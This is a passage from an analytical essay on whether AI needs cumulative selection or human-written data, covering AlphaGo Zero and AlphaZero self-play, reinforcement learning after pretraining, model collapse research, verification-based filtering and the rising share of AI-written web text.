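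A possible answer is that those channels were already full. If young chimpanzees can learn only about as much from their mothers as their mothers learned from theirs, each generation gets the same benefit and nothing builds up. But this isn't clear. Most animals seem to learn far less from watching a parent than they could, so the limit may have been the effort of learning more, or a lack of anything more worth learning. The decisive change could then have been a particular invention, such as language, that made existing channels much more useful. This would undermine Pope's explanation of the sudden growth, but not the estimate of how fast culture moves now.

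Much of what an educated adult knows how to do is not in the genes, and much of that knowledge is now on the web. Some of it came from something like cumulative selection, as when hunters kept methods that worked without knowing why, and some came from people who understood what they were doing.

### The borrowing objection

People who think human-level intelligence requires cumulative selection can explain the success of language models by pointing to their training data. Gradient descent may not need a population of competing programs, but the models learn from text written by people whose brains evolved and whose culture accumulated over thousands of years. On this view, language models depend on the results of selection, so their success can't show that selection is unnecessary.

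If borrowing explains everything these systems can do, a system that learns nothing from people should do badly. DeepMind tested this with the board game Go. The original AlphaGo began by learning to predict experts' moves, and a version of it defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, saw no human games. It started with random parameters and played against itself:

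1. Before each move, it explored 1,600 possible continuations, using its network to choose which to look at.
2. After each game, training adjusted the network to favour the moves that this search had favoured, and to predict the winner better.
3. The improved network made the next search stronger.

The search provides a target for every move, so the network doesn't have to learn from wins and losses alone. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was outplaying it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred some that professionals had not known.

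Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero surpassed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

AlphaZero also used less selection. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current best one only if it won at least 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this contest and kept updating a single network. It beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The two systems differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that dropping the contest helped, but AlphaZero didn't need the contest to win.

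These results show that a machine can exceed people at something difficult without human examples or a population of rivals, but not that it can become generally intelligent without them. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the rules provided a perfect simulator and settled who won. Engineers also supplied the network design and the search method. Karpathy regards Go as "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", too simple and closed to reveal much about learning in the real world.

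### Reinforcement after reading

Many recent language models combine the two approaches by learning first from text and then from rewards for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. For example, the model that Qiu and colleagues trained on number puzzles could already solve 10% of them before that training.

A model with that 10% success rate has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer to learn from if it tries a puzzle eight times. If its success rate were one in a million, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. Pretraining provides the early successes that practice builds on.

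Practice can take a model beyond anything in its training text. The OpenAI agents that proved a new result about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 could not have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. Borrowing from human text doesn't explain everything these systems achieve, though it may explain how they were able to start. In 2025 Karpathy wrote that AI had no single algorithm that could be put into the world and learn from experience alone. A general system that began with random parameters and no human text would be a much better test than AlphaZero of whether AI needs that text.

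The force of the borrowing objection depends on what "necessary" means. Selection isn't logically necessary, since a mind without it is not a contradiction, and the objection doesn't change that. The objection also doesn't affect the claim that the first intelligence needed selection, because language models had designers and so can't be evidence about minds that had none.

The objection does strengthen the claim that every intelligence has selection somewhere in its ancestry. A pocket calculator is linked to selection only through its designers, but a language model also learns from what evolved minds have written, which makes its link much closer. However, AlphaZero shows that some very capable systems lack this closer link.

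The objection does not support the claim that each new intelligence needs cumulative selection of its own. Learning from the products of selection is different from undergoing selection, just as a student can learn calculus without repeating its history. A defender could make the weaker claim that a general intelligence needs either its own selection or access to what other selected minds have produced. Current evidence is consistent with this claim but gives no reason to expect a new AI system to need a market or an evolving population of programs.

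### When models learn from models

If models depend on a store of human work, the spread of their own writing on the web could affect later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, in which each model learns from the output of the one before and the models gradually become less faithful to the original data. Rare things disappear first, and later models produce less and less variety.

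Part of the cause is sampling error. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its sentences mentions the bird. A successor trained only on those sentences cannot learn that the bird exists. If the bird does appear, its frequency in the sample may still be wrong, and the successor will then learn the wrong frequency.

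Models trained in sequence, each on the previous one's output, change by the same process as genetic drift, in which a gene with no advantage spreads or disappears by chance. Shumailov and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, such a series always ends up producing a single item. Repeated copying therefore accumulates errors when nothing selects among the copies.

They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacements, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Each model lost some accuracy on the original articles, and some began to produce text that the first model would never have written. The loss was minor when every round kept a random 10% of the original data.

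### Keeping the human data

In that experiment new text replaced old text, but developers can keep human writing and add model output to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two policies by training several series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every round when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and all earlier stories.

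They also explain the difference with a simple model that fits a line to data. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the second round makes up only half of the collection and the third only a third, and the error that round i adds shrinks as 1/i². The total can then never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

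or about 1.64 times the error from one round.

This evidence has limits. The largest language model in the study had 125 million parameters, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that proofs about fitting lines may not carry over to modern systems. In a test with pictures of faces, errors still grew, though slowly, when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The original children's stories also came from OpenAI's models, so keeping a fixed original collection protected the later models, regardless of who or what wrote it.

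*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that mixing in synthetic data generally does lasting harm unless its share shrinks towards zero. But it compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing. A model trained on a mixture can be worse than one trained only on human text without deteriorating from round to round.

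Such confusion is common. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one experiment with images, errors doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of collapse depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers discard all earlier data, but that losing rare material is a real danger. Schaeffer also worked on the study of accumulating data, so the two papers are not independent.

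### Filtering as selection

Developers can also check what models write before using it for training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of model output was much better for training than unchecked output, and in some cases better than the full set of human-written data.

Testing a model's answers brings selection back. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the next model learns by gradient descent from those that pass. If one answer in ten passes, choosing it supplies 3.3 bits, so a million unrelated problems could supply up to 3.3 million bits in a single round, far more than competition among firms provides. This is a form of cumulative selection in which the population consists of answers.

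Checking, like any selection, favours whatever passes the test. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that checking makes models drift towards the checker's errors instead of repeating their own. A proof checker makes almost no errors, so this hardly matters in mathematics. If the checker is another language model judging essays, its preferences could gradually replace those of human readers. *SynthSentry* (2026) adds that the usual remedies assume developers control the process, know which model wrote the text, or have labels for it. Developers often have none of these for text collected from the web.

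### Can the web keep supplying ability?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach half in late 2029. The estimates come from 5.1 million pages and are corrected for errors in AI-text detection.

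AI text appears on 11.6% of pages on the sites that other important sites link to most, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. Developers could reduce its share of training data by giving more weight to well-connected sites, but much of the rare material is probably on small sites, such as those of local organisations, and on personal pages. Old copies of the web also still contain the human writing that trained earlier models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that a steady supply of new human data can prevent collapse if it has enough weight in training.

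Preventing collapse only preserves what models can already do. New abilities require adding something new to the store. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it. His colleague Khurram Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. For example, to teach a drone to fly by echolocation using synthetic data, experts would first have to work out what it needs to know. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts.

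This is a good argument against relying on invented data about the physical world. It is weaker where a computer can check an answer, since models can then discover things no person has taught them. Who wrote a page also matters less than whether it records anything new. Later models can learn from a bug fix that an AI agent has tested and posted, but they learn almost nothing from a thousand rewordings of an old page, even if people wrote them all.
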